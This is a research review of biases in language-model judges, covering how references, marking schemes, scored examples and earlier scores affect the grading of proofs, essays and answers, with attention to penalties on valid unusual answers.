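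Better references can still help strong judges. An expert rewrote 23 of the GPT-4o references for LLMBar-Adversarial without seeing the responses being compared, and GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five more correct pairs out of 319. The researchers had picked those 23 cases because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so its accuracy on them could hardly fall.

Weak judges don't always benefit from a reference, either. The smallest Llama judge that Lyu and colleagues tested agreed with the annotators 58.7% of the time without the human response and 56.8% with it. The judge's strength also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash got so much worse on FRANK when it already had the article. Lee and colleagues saw capable judges overrule references that conflicted with their prior knowledge, but caution that their results may not carry over to summarisation. A judge usually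 has no prior knowledge of which details a news article contained, so it has less basis for overruling a reference.

The instructions probably matter more for strong judges. With GPT-4o, RefEval was slightly better than no reference, while RefMatch was 2.2 points worse. This would make sense if a strong judge can already recognise good answers and being told to match the reference overrides its judgment. Unlike the prompts for L2-Bench and BenGER, neither prompt tells the judge that a good answer may differ from the reference. None of these experiments tests whether adding such a sentence would prevent false rejections, although it would be easy to try on FRANK.

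Results from machine translation suggest another explanation. A sentence has many good translations, yet Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, found that a reference translation helped judges more than the original sentence did. GPT-3.5 ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human raters 75.9% of the time when it saw only the translations, 87.6% with the original sentences, 89.1% with the references and 87.6% with both. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 73.7%, 80.7%, 88.7% and 84.3%. Both models therefore did worse with the source and reference together than with the reference alone, whereas on FRANK it was adding the reference that undid much of the benefit of the source.

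Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models' weakness at comparing text across languages, though the models they tested are now old. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found something similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it could see the English source, the share of translation errors it caught fell by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. But the references also differ in content, since a reference translation has to carry the whole meaning of the original, while a reference summary leaves out most of the article. So a translation can be easy to check against its reference even if the two share few words, but a summary that selects other facts can't be checked against its reference.

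## Mathematical proofs that take a different route from the reference solution

Two valid proofs of the same theorem may share no steps. Proofs are a better test for a novelty penalty than summaries because a mathematician can check an unusual proof without comparing it to another one.

### How a proof judge awards marks

A proof judge usually receives the problem, the proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme, a rubric written for that one problem. The scheme splits the reference solution into checkpoints worth seven points in total, the scale used at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also lists point deductions, as well as observations that earn no credit.

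Suppose the problem is to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The reference solution uses induction: it checks the claim for n = 1, then shows that if the claim holds for one value of n, it holds for the next. An invented marking scheme might read:

The rubric gives 1 point for checking the case n = 1, 2 points for assuming the claim for n and writing the next sum as n² + (2n + 1), and 4 points for showing that this equals (n + 1)² and concluding.

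A student instead writes the sum forwards and then backwards:

S = 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1)

S = (2n − 1) + … + 3 + 1

Each column adds up to 2n and there are n columns, so 2S = 2n² and S = n². The proof is complete but reaches none of the checkpoints, so a judge that follows the scheme literally gives it 0 out of 7. A more flexible judge might accept the columns in place of the second and third checkpoints but still deduct a point for the missing case n = 1, which this proof doesn't need.

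Some real marking schemes are nearly as narrow. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small open model to write olympiad proofs, and includes three of the marking schemes used. One is for a problem that asks how many pairs of paths across a grid never meet, when each path can only go up or right. The scheme awards six of its seven points for counting all 4,900 pairs and subtracting the 3,150 that meet. A student could instead count the non-meeting pairs directly, one diagonal of the grid at a time, and also get 1,750. Read literally, the scheme would give that student one point, for the answer.

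A grading scheme can allow for several methods if its author thinks of them. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the schemes from reference solutions and told it to list separate checkpoints for separate methods. One *QED-Nano* scheme, for a geometry problem, has two such lists. But the experts who reviewed Gemini's trial schemes complained that partial credit typically followed the official solution. For one olympiad problem, Gemini's scheme based partial credit on steps in the official solution. The official scheme based it on how strong a bound the student had proved, which makes it much easier to treat different methods alike.

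### ProofGrader

Ma and colleagues built a judge called ProofGrader and tested it on 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 competition problems. Human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 using marking schemes, but were told to credit valid methods that the schemes didn't cover. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time.

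Six models, all now more than a year old, then graded the proofs with different material in the prompt. The table shows results for three of the models. The first figure is the average absolute error in points, and the figure in brackets is how far above or below the experts the judge scored on average.

| Material in the prompt | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 (+0.92) | 2.11 (+1.50) | 3.00 (+2.61) |
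| Reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 2.37 (+1.89) |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.83 (+1.00) |
| Both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.34 (+0.63) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

Without a reference solution or grading scheme, all six judges gave scores that were too high. Adding either one made every judge more accurate and lowered its average score.

o3's average scores fell, but its scores for strong proofs rose, so it wasn't simply becoming harsher on valid proofs. Without any material, it over-scored weak proofs, which the experts had given 0 to 2, by 1.7 points on average. With both the reference and the scheme, it gave strong proofs, which the experts had given 5 to 7, an average of 0.8 points more than it did without them.

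Ma and colleagues think that, without a reference solution, o3 has trouble judging how much progress a proof makes. When o3 graded one proof without a reference solution, it called the argument "essentially correct" and gave it 7. When it had the solution, it identified a key inequality as false and gave the same proof 1.

Some strong proofs could still have lost points even though strong proofs gained on average. If one in ten took another route and lost two points because of the scheme, the other nine would need to gain only about 1.1 points each to produce the same average.

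The final version of ProofGrader gives o3 both kinds of material, runs it five times and takes the median score. This median was more than one point above the expert score on 10.8% of the proofs and more than one point below it on 12.2%. To find out why, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the expert score by at least two points.

Most of the under-scoring that Ma and colleagues describe has little to do with unusual methods. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and produced a valid proof. Human graders mark the final argument, but ProofGrader also penalised the false start. In another, DeepSeek-R1 analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression, and ProofGrader penalised the same mistake twice. In a third, o3 solved a geometry problem with coordinates but mislabelled a point, and ProofGrader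 treated everything that depended on that point as unproven. Only the coordinate proof might count as an unusual method, and Ma and colleagues attribute its lost marks to the mislabelled point.

ProofGrader also sometimes gave too much credit to elaborate methods. Gemini built one argument around a custom "height function" but never checked a condition the argument needed, and ProofGrader still gave it substantial credit. It over-scored some false proofs because their layout resembled the marking scheme.

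As in the school physics experiment, the human graders and the judge worked from the same material, so comparing their scores may not reveal errors that both made. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment before grading. When the researchers had Gemini write new grading schemes with the same prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16.

### Choosing the closest of several references

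Another approach is to find a reference that uses the same method as the proof. For *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) collected many solutions to each problem from an online maths forum. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then works in five steps:

1. It groups the reference solutions that have the same main ideas in the same order and picks one to represent each group.
2. It lists the main ideas in the proof it has to grade and finds the group that matches them best.
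3. It breaks that group's representative solution into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. It divides seven points among the main steps.
5. It checks the proof for errors, including contradictions with the reference, and awards the points.

If the forum had both solutions to the odd-number problem, the judge would grade the student who added the columns against a scheme written for that method.

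The study tested this on two sets of proofs. One came from MathArena, a site that publishes human-graded solutions by many models, and the other was Gemini's solutions to 90 problems from IMO shortlists. To see which steps mattered, the study also tested a shorter version that finds the closest reference and grades the proof without writing a scheme.

| Method | MathArena: error | MathArena: Spearman | Shortlist: error | Shortlist: Spearman |
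|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 2.32 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.60 |
| Closest reference, no scheme | 2.27 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 0.71 |
| All five steps | 1.49 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.74 |

The closest reference accounted for most of the improvement in rank order, and the marking scheme for most of the reduction in error. A variant that awards points for reaching the reference's intermediate results, or equivalent ones, cut the MathArena error further, to 1.26. Grading each proof several times and averaging the scores didn't explain the gains.

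Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test a version with one fixed reference per problem, so it's unclear how much the matching helps with unusual proofs. It may have had little to fix, since every version, including the one with no reference, gave 6 or 7 to the shortlist proofs that the human graders had marked correct. Any of those proofs that took an unusual route therefore lost at most one point. However, Gemini was grading its own work, and it may follow its own unusual arguments more easily than other people's.

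For unfinished proofs, the novelty penalty is part of *RefGrader*'s grading prompt. The prompt allows partial credit for incomplete steps from the reference, but none for an incomplete alternative step, "even if the core insight is correct". If the forum had only induction proofs of the result about odd numbers, a student who checked n = 1 and stopped might get a point, while one who wrote the sum in both directions and stopped would get zero.

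### Strict and flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues' standard prompt is more permissive. It describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", so a proof can earn full marks without resembling it. If a proof uses another valid method, the judge must match its steps to checkpoints with the same logical role and must not deduct points for steps that method doesn't need. The researchers compared this prompt with a strict one that requires the judge to follow the marking scheme. Both prompts included the reference solution and the scheme.

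| Judge | Flexible: error | Strict: error | Flexible: rank agreement | Strict: rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The strict prompt lowered each judge's average score by 0.3 to 0.4 points. This made o3 less accurate, because its average was already right, but it made the other two more accurate, because their averages had been too high.

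With the strict prompt, all three judges ranked the proofs of each problem less accurately, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's. The prompt therefore probably lowered the scores of some proofs more than others. Those could be the proofs that took a different route from the official solution, but nobody checked, and the drops in tau are small enough that chance might explain them.

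Differences in prompt wording also complicate the earlier comparison of materials. The prompt with only a marking scheme required the judge to follow it exactly, while the prompt that also included a reference solution made the scheme advisory. For o3, removing the reference and changing the wording together lowered the average score by 0.37 points, while the strict wording alone lowered it by 0.30.

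Qu and colleagues found that a strict prompt made the judge's relative scores more accurate. They tested five prompts on 438 human-graded proofs, with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Before comparing its scores with the human ones, they subtracted the average for each problem so that overall harshness or leniency wouldn't count as error. The strict prompt adapted from Ma and colleagues had an error of 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible one and between 1.36 and 1.57 for the other three.

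But that strict prompt gives mixed instructions about alternative methods. It keeps the line about sufficiency, though it includes no reference solution, and it still tells the judge to match alternative steps to equivalent checkpoints. It also tells the judge to "auto-penalize" the omission of a step in the scheme, whereas the flexible prompt forbids deductions for unnecessary steps. A judge could use the strict prompt to justify either a 7 or a 0 for the student who added the columns.

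Adding a reference solution to the strict prompt slightly raised GPT-OSS-20B's error, from 1.19 to 1.26, on a different set of proofs. That error was measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, so the increase means only that the two models agreed less.

### Leniency towards students

Language models wrote all the proofs in these experiments, and such proofs may be easier for judges to grade than students' work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Four judges received a reference answer, a step-by-step rubric and 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert score by at least two points on 29% of the students' answers, but on 13% of model-written answers to the same problems. A second human grader re-marked 50 of the students' answers and never differed from the first by two points or more.

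The researchers examined 64 of Gemini's large errors in grading students' work. Gemini and the expert disagreed about how heavily to penalize a mistake in 26 cases and about gaps in the logic in 20. Another 18 involved missing steps or unconventional presentation. A fourth category, for valid methods that the rubric didn't cover, had no cases. Gemini was typically too lenient, for example giving full marks for a correct final answer when the student had skipped required work.

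Gemini graded one student's answer leniently because it classified the answer as a valid alternative method. Students had to find the starting value that makes a sequence geometric, meaning each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The student wrote a correct equation for the running totals, followed it with "Solving gives: a = 1" and left the second part of the question blank. Gemini gave the answer 7 out of 14, while the expert gave it 1.

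Mao and colleagues blame Gemini, because the student hadn't shown the steps that the rubric required. But the student's equation does give the correct value if it has to hold for every term, so the expert may also have graded an unfamiliar approach too harshly. If so, a fairer judge would look lenient by comparison.

The empty category is the closest any of these four papers comes to measuring a novelty penalty. None scores alternative-method proofs separately, and Mao and colleagues don't report how many students used a valid method outside the rubric. If only ten did, a judge that badly misgrades a quarter of such answers would still have about a 6% chance of grading all ten without a large error.

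Ma and colleagues' proofs would allow a more direct test. *RefGrader*'s matching step could sort the proofs by whether they follow the solution behind the marking scheme, and experts could regrade the valid ones without seeing the scheme. Comparing the judge's errors on the two groups, with and without the reference material, would then give D(k) − D(0). The main obstacle is the small number of usable proofs. Fewer than 130 of the 435 scored 6 or more, and probably only a minority of those took a different route.

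## How verdicts and scores attached to examples shift the judge

A reference solution usually influences a judge only through its content. A scored example also carries a verdict or score, which can change how the judge treats every answer, whether familiar or novel. The cleanest way to separate the effect of the content from that of the verdict or score is to change one and keep the other fixed, but few experiments do this.

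### Label balance and the threshold

When a prompt contains labelled examples, a language model picks up how often each label occurs as well as what the labels mean. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, cite earlier work in which GPT-3 sorted texts into categories and favoured whichever label most of its examples carried. This is called label bias. In a judge, it would shift the odds of "Yes" and "No" before the answer itself has any influence:

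P(Yes) / P(No) = L(x) × B

L(x) is how strongly the answer x favours acceptance, and B is the prior odds set by the examples. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum. The judge accepts the answer if

ln L(x) + b > 0, where b = ln B

The bias term b is the same for every answer. Suppose the judge takes the proportions in its examples at face value, so that three accepting examples out of four give prior odds of 3 to 1 and b = 1.1. If an answer's content favours rejection by 2 to 1, then ln L(x) = −0.7. The sum is 0.4, and the judge accepts an answer that it would have rejected with balanced examples. Three invented answers show what happens in both directions:

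| Answer | Odds from content alone | Two of four examples accept | Three of four reject | Three of four accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, familiar | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1: accept | 2 to 1: accept | 18 to 1: accept |
| Valid, unusual | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1: accept | 2 to 3: reject | 6 to 1: accept |
| Invalid | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2: reject | 1 to 6: reject | 3 to 2: accept |

Examples with "reject" verdicts create a novelty penalty here because the unusual answer was already closer to the threshold. Examples with "accept" verdicts keep the judge from rejecting that answer, but they also cause it to accept the invalid one.

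### An experiment with fixed answers

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether label balance has this effect on a real judge. One model answered questions about short videos, and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each answer against a reference answer. The judge's prompt contained four examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict.

The main comparison used 200 answers from each of the NExT-QA and MSVD-QA datasets. The answers stayed the same when the examples changed, so any change in the verdicts came from the judge. Two people labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements. By these labels, 113 of the NExT-QA answers and 127 of the MSVD-QA answers were valid.

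| Accepting examples out of four | NExT-QA: accepted | Valid rejected (of 113) | Invalid accepted (of 87) | MSVD-QA: accepted | Valid rejected (of 127) | Invalid accepted (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 30 | 33 | 64.0% | 30 | 31 |
| Two, first set | 55.5% | 42 | 40 | 61.5% | 39 | 35 |
| Two, second set | 55.0% | 36 | 33 | 66.0% | 27 | 32 |
| Three | 86.0% | 7 | 66 | 83.0% | 13 | 52 |
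| Human labels | 56.5% | – | – | 63.5% | – | – |

With three accepting examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With three rejecting examples, the judge's rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate on both. Rejecting examples did not make this judge harsher in the range tested, and on NExT-QA it rejected slightly fewer valid answers with three rejecting examples than with either balanced set.

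The simple rule predicts a shift in both directions. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so accepting examples pushed it further while rejecting examples had to overcome that lean. But the table shows little sign of a lean, since with balanced examples the judge accepted fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. Lowering b should also reduce acceptance whether or not the judge starts with a lean, unless very few answers are just above the threshold. The judge's log-odds for each answer would show how many were, but the researchers didn't record them.

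Something else about the accepting set may also have made the judge lenient. The researchers tested each skew with only one set of four examples and used the same sets on both datasets. The accepting set also had a different mix of question types, with more about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues think this mix is unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because the judge's acceptance rates for the question types differed by only about 9 points. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address the content of the examples. If the accepted answers matched their references only loosely, the judge could have learned a looser standard from those texts.

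Both sets of examples with balanced verdicts kept the judge's acceptance rate within 2.5 points of the human rate, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out. Individual verdicts were still unreliable. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 30% to 41% of the answers, compared with 33% and 37% when three of the four examples were accepting.

Ahmad and colleagues also propose estimating the judge's bias toward each label and correcting for it directly, but they leave testing this to future work. They didn't sort the valid answers by similarity to the examples or the reference, so the experiment doesn't show whether the unusual ones were nearer the threshold, as the invented case assumes.

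### Variation between single examples

A developer who uses only one example can't balance the labels. Ahmad and colleagues drew five examples and ran the full test sets with each one alone. The judge's acceptance rate ranged from 53% to 71% on NExT-QA and from 65% to 79% on MSVD-QA. The first example raised the NExT-QA rate by 16 points over a prompt with no example. The average rise across all five was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

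Not all of this spread comes from the judge. The examples were also given to the model that answered the questions, to show it what an answer should look like, so its answers may have varied with them. For instance, longer sample answers encouraged longer answers.

The label explains only part of the spread in acceptance rates. The researchers drew the first example before they controlled the labels, so it is excluded here. Of the other four, two carried an accepting verdict and two a rejecting one. Acceptance averaged 5 points higher with the accepting examples on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA. But on NExT-QA, one of the accepting examples produced a slightly lower rate than one of the rejecting examples.

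Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws and reporting the standard deviation. Using four examples per prompt also seems to help, since the four-example sets differed by only about 4 points on NExT-QA and 2 on MSVD-QA, apart from the set with three accepting verdicts.

### Marked essays and the middle of the scale

A numerical mark gives the judge more information than a yes-or-no verdict. Several marked examples also show which part of the scale the marker uses and how far apart the marks are. In Yeadon and colleagues' essay experiment, the judges seem to have learned little from the examples beyond this range and spread.

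The essays came from a physics course at Durham University and covered topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics and the debate between Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper about how science advances. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words and received a total out of 100. Five people marked every script. Yeadon and colleagues chose five scripts ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile of average human marks and put them into the prompt with their marks. The five judges from the school physics experiment then marked the other 55 scripts.

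| Material in the prompt | Mean mark | Standard deviation | Committee's average error | Committee's Spearman correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Marking scheme and five marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 (between markers) | 0.05 (between markers) |

The marking scheme alone changed little, so the marked scripts probably account for most of the change in the third row. They brought the judges' average mark to within about 2 points of the human average and cut the committee's error by three-quarters. They also left the judges' marks in a narrower range than the human marks and did not improve how the judges ranked the answers.

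The human markers hardly agreed with one another about the order of the essays either, so no judge could have matched all of them. A rough calculation from the spread of the human marks suggests that giving every essay a 66 would have produced an average error of two or three marks, slightly lower than the committee's already low error. DeepSeek-V3.2, the one judge that the researchers ran repeatedly, put the essays in much the same order each time when it was shown no marked essays, with a correlation above 0.8 between runs. Its low agreement with the human ranking therefore didn't come from random judging.

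The example marks may have caused some of the squeezing. The marks in the prompt that Yeadon and colleagues print range only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or from 61 to 71 on the 100-point scale. Each is the average of scores from five markers who disagreed, and averaging pulls such scores toward the middle. A judge that took the examples literally would place nearly all essays within a ten-point band.

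An exceptional essay would lose the most from this. Suppose it deserves 82, about two and a half standard deviations above the human average. A judge that ordered the essays perfectly but used the narrower scale would give it about 75. A judge whose marks had no relation to quality would give it 64 on average, like any other essay. If the department awarded a prize for marks over 80, the essay would miss out under either judge. Yeadon and colleagues didn't measure this effect, which would have been hard because their markers didn't agree on which essays were exceptional. An unusual essay of average quality would lose little from a narrower scale, so the effect isn't quite a novelty penalty.

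### Compression without examples

Judges compress their scores even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models score 1,000 essays by American school students from 1 to 6, using only the official rubric. Essays that human raters had scored 1 received 2.15 on average, and those scored 6 received 4.00, though only ten essays had a human score of 6. All 18 models showed this compression.

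Scored examples can reduce this compression if they cover the whole scale. For *MADRAG* (2026), Keramati, Zhou and colleagues gave a judge one human-scored essay for each possible score, choosing the one most similar to the essay under review. They looked at 2,474 cases in which at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score for a trait such as organisation. When a single judge scored all the traits, it came within one point of that extreme score 47.7% of the time without examples and 56.6% with them. The gain was much larger when a separate judge scored each trait, from 42.4% to 75.3%.

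A judge that gave more extreme scores, deserved or not, would also do better on cases chosen this way. Keramati and colleagues also ran each setup only once. Still, the contrast with the Durham essays suggests the range of the example marks matters. Nobody has tested this by showing the same judge the same number of examples with a narrow and a wide range of marks. The method may also work less well for unusual essays, because even the most similar scored essay could be quite different from them.

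Developers can instead leave the prompt alone and correct the scores afterwards. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each human score begins on a model's scale, then applied those boundaries to the remaining essays. The results varied with what they corrected:

| Scoring method | Agreement with humans (weighted kappa) | Essays with a human score of 5 or 6 that got a 5 or 6 | Essays off by two points or more |
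|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model, corrected | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Average of three models, corrected | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Average of three models plus essay length, corrected | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Correcting the best model alone gave many more strong essays a high score but tripled the number of large errors, because scores that are mostly 3s and 4s don't contain enough detail to spread the essays out again. Adding essay length solved most of the problem, since the human raters strongly favoured long essays. Length would be a poor way to correct a penalty on novelty, because it would mark down a brilliant essay for being short. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions with serious consequences.

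### A score attached to the reference answer

Reference answers can have scores attached too. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, became interested in this while evaluating a financial assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point response to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated responses changed.

Li and colleagues had five judges score responses from 1 to 5, with a reference answer to the same question in the prompt. The 5-point references came from the datasets, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote others meant to deserve each score from 1 to 4. When the reference had a score below 5, three of the judges tended to give the response a similar score. The 5-point references didn't have the same effect, and the judges agreed with human scores better with them than with other references or none. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using only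 5-point references.

GPT-4o still gave a different score to about 46% of the responses when the full-mark reference was present. By comparison, reversing the order of the score descriptions in the rubric changed about 23% of scores, even though the rubric's meaning stayed the same.

This experiment can't show whether the number attached to the reference pulled the judge's scores toward it. The lower-scored references were also worse answers, so content and score changed together. A judge that found a response about as good as a mediocre reference would be right to give it a similar score. Attaching different scores to the same reference would separate the two explanations.

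### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A score can also appear in the prompt without any example, as when a system sends a rejected answer back for revision and keeps the old score in the record the next judge reads. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges 20 fixed texts to score from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. They picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text's quality.

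Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this record. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while scores from two of the Llama models barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, perhaps because a judge can base its own assessment of code on firmer evidence.

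The earlier score was always a failing one and always came with an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. The effect also didn't always depend on how low the earlier score was. On one creative text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.0 without the record and about 4.4 with it, almost regardless of whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, higher earlier scores led to higher new ones. For the creative text, GPT-4.1 may have responded mainly to an earlier judge having failed it.

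This could prolong a novelty penalty. If a judge wrongly rejects an unusual answer and the system keeps the score, the next judge to see that score is more likely to reject the answer too. In a second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, on classifying business messages, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when it could see the earlier wrong label.

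Neither of two prompt remedies helped on the summary. The record lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points without them, by 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and by 0.63 with a request for step-by-step reasoning. The warning did better on messages that the other model had classified correctly. A wrong earlier label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on these from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was present. Removing the old score from the prompt avoids the problem regardless of the task.

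### Good, poor and unrelated examples

If a scored example helps mainly by setting the scale, an example from a different kind of task should work about as well as one from the same kind. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) compared the two by giving their judge, GPT-5.4, an example from the same category as the prompt, such as maths or safety, or from another one. GPT-5.4 had scored the examples itself. The judge scored four responses to each of about 1,750 prompts from 1 to 10, and was counted as correct only if it gave the best response the highest score without a tie.

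| Addition to the prompt | Accuracy, one score per response | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Poor response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one poor response | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| One-sentence criterion, no example | 74.7% | 83.6% |

When the judge gave one score, the example from another category worked exactly as well as the good response from the same category. Lail and Markham take this as a sign that the benefit comes from the scale, not the content. But each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so most of these gains are too small to distinguish from no effect. Averaging eight scores helped far more but cost about five times as much, and the examples then added almost nothing. The one-sentence criterion, which told the judge what to focus on in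 that category, helped both with one score and with eight averaged scores.

Like the earlier comparisons of two answers, this test could miss a large shift in scores, because lowering all four scores equally doesn't change which response ranks highest.

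## How the number and variety of examples change verdicts

If a judge rejects good answers because they differ from its one example, showing it more examples may help, depending on what they contain. For instance, ten proposals about portion sizes would do little to help a judge assess a proposal about timetables.

### A model of coverage

A simple model illustrates the difference between adding references and adding variety. Suppose the valid answers to a question fall into several kinds, and kind i makes up a share p_i of them. A developer draws k references at random from the valid answers. Each draw misses kind i with probability 1 − p_i, so all k draws miss it with probability (1 − p_i)^k. The expected share of valid answers whose kind is missing from the prompt is

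U(k) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^k

Suppose that half of all good proposals for the school canteen change the portions, 20% change the menu, 10% change the timetable, 10% have pupils order in advance, 5% remove the trays and 5% reuse leftovers. Suppose also that the judge rejects 5% of valid answers of a kind it has seen and 30% of valid answers of other kinds, the same rates as the invented one-reference judge earlier.

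| References in the prompt | Valid answers of an uncovered kind | Valid answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1, drawn at random | 68.5% | 22.1% |
| 4, drawn at random | 32.6% | 13.1% |
| 10, drawn at random | 15.2% | 8.8% |
| 4, one for each of the commonest kinds | 10% | 7.5% |
| 6, one for each kind | 0% | 5% |

Four well-chosen references do better than ten random ones because random draws mostly repeat the common kinds of answer. After ten draws, a kind with a 5% share still has a 60% chance of being absent. It takes 23 draws before the expected share of answers whose kind is missing from the references falls below 5%.

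In this model, only answers of a kind missing from the references are at risk, and a single reference fully protects its kind. Under these assumptions, extra references leave fewer answers subject to the novelty penalty but don't shrink the penalty itself. The gap between covered and uncovered answers stays at 25 points as long as any kind is uncovered.

A judge that generalises from its references could behave quite differently from the coverage model. Suppose there are two possible rules, either that only changes to portions are acceptable or that all six kinds are. If the judge treats the references as random draws from the acceptable answers, a portion reference is certain under the first rule and has a 50% chance under the second. Each portion reference therefore doubles the odds of the narrow rule, so four in a row favour it by 16 to 1 and ten by 1,024 to 1. These repeats have no effect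 in the coverage model, but here they make the judge stricter towards every other kind of change, although a single menu reference would rule out the narrow rule.

### Adding more examples

Most experiments on the number of examples use scored examples and measure agreement with people across all answers, so they test these ideas only indirectly. In the early experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the judges compared pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. With three examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first on 77.5% of pairs, up from 65.0% without examples. But on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often with examples as without them.

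Greater consistency didn't always mean less bias. Without examples, GPT-3.5 favoured whichever answer came first in 50% of pairs and the second in 1.2%. With examples, it favoured the first in 16.2% and the second in 28.7%. One of the three examples had a verdict for A, one for B and one a tie, so they may have worked mainly by changing how readily the judges gave each verdict.

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 29 rating tasks and also found that examples changed average agreement with people only slightly. Each judge saw one example for every possible label, taken from items on which the human raters agreed. Average agreement rose by 0.8 points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.14 points for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 points for Llama-3 70B.

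These averages combine tasks with very different results. When Claude rated the fluency of summaries, examples raised its agreement with people from 4.5% to 35.57%. Much of the disagreement arose because Claude used the labels differently from the human raters. Van den Burg and colleagues also used a small set of human-rated items to build a table that replaced each of the judge's labels with the one people most often gave to the same items. With no examples in the prompt, the table raised Claude's agreement on fluency to about 80%.

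Like any uniform correction, such a table can't remove a novelty penalty. The examples may not have helped unconventional summaries much either. Items on which raters agree are a sensible choice for showing what a label means, but they probably include few unconventional summaries.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples. Its test checks whether a judge could replace one human annotator. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label and measures how much agreement among the three falls. A judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

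On five datasets, Omar and colleagues gave the judges between 0 and 15 randomly chosen examples. In most cases, the results changed little beyond three to five examples. But the number mattered more on EPIC, where the task is to judge whether short online replies are ironic. And on SOMOS, which contains ratings of synthetic speech, two of the Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples.

People agree weakly on EPIC (0.20) and hardly at all on SOMOS (0.05), measured on a scale like Cohen's kappa. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only for datasets that reach at least 0.2, so the continued improvement on SOMOS may not mean much.

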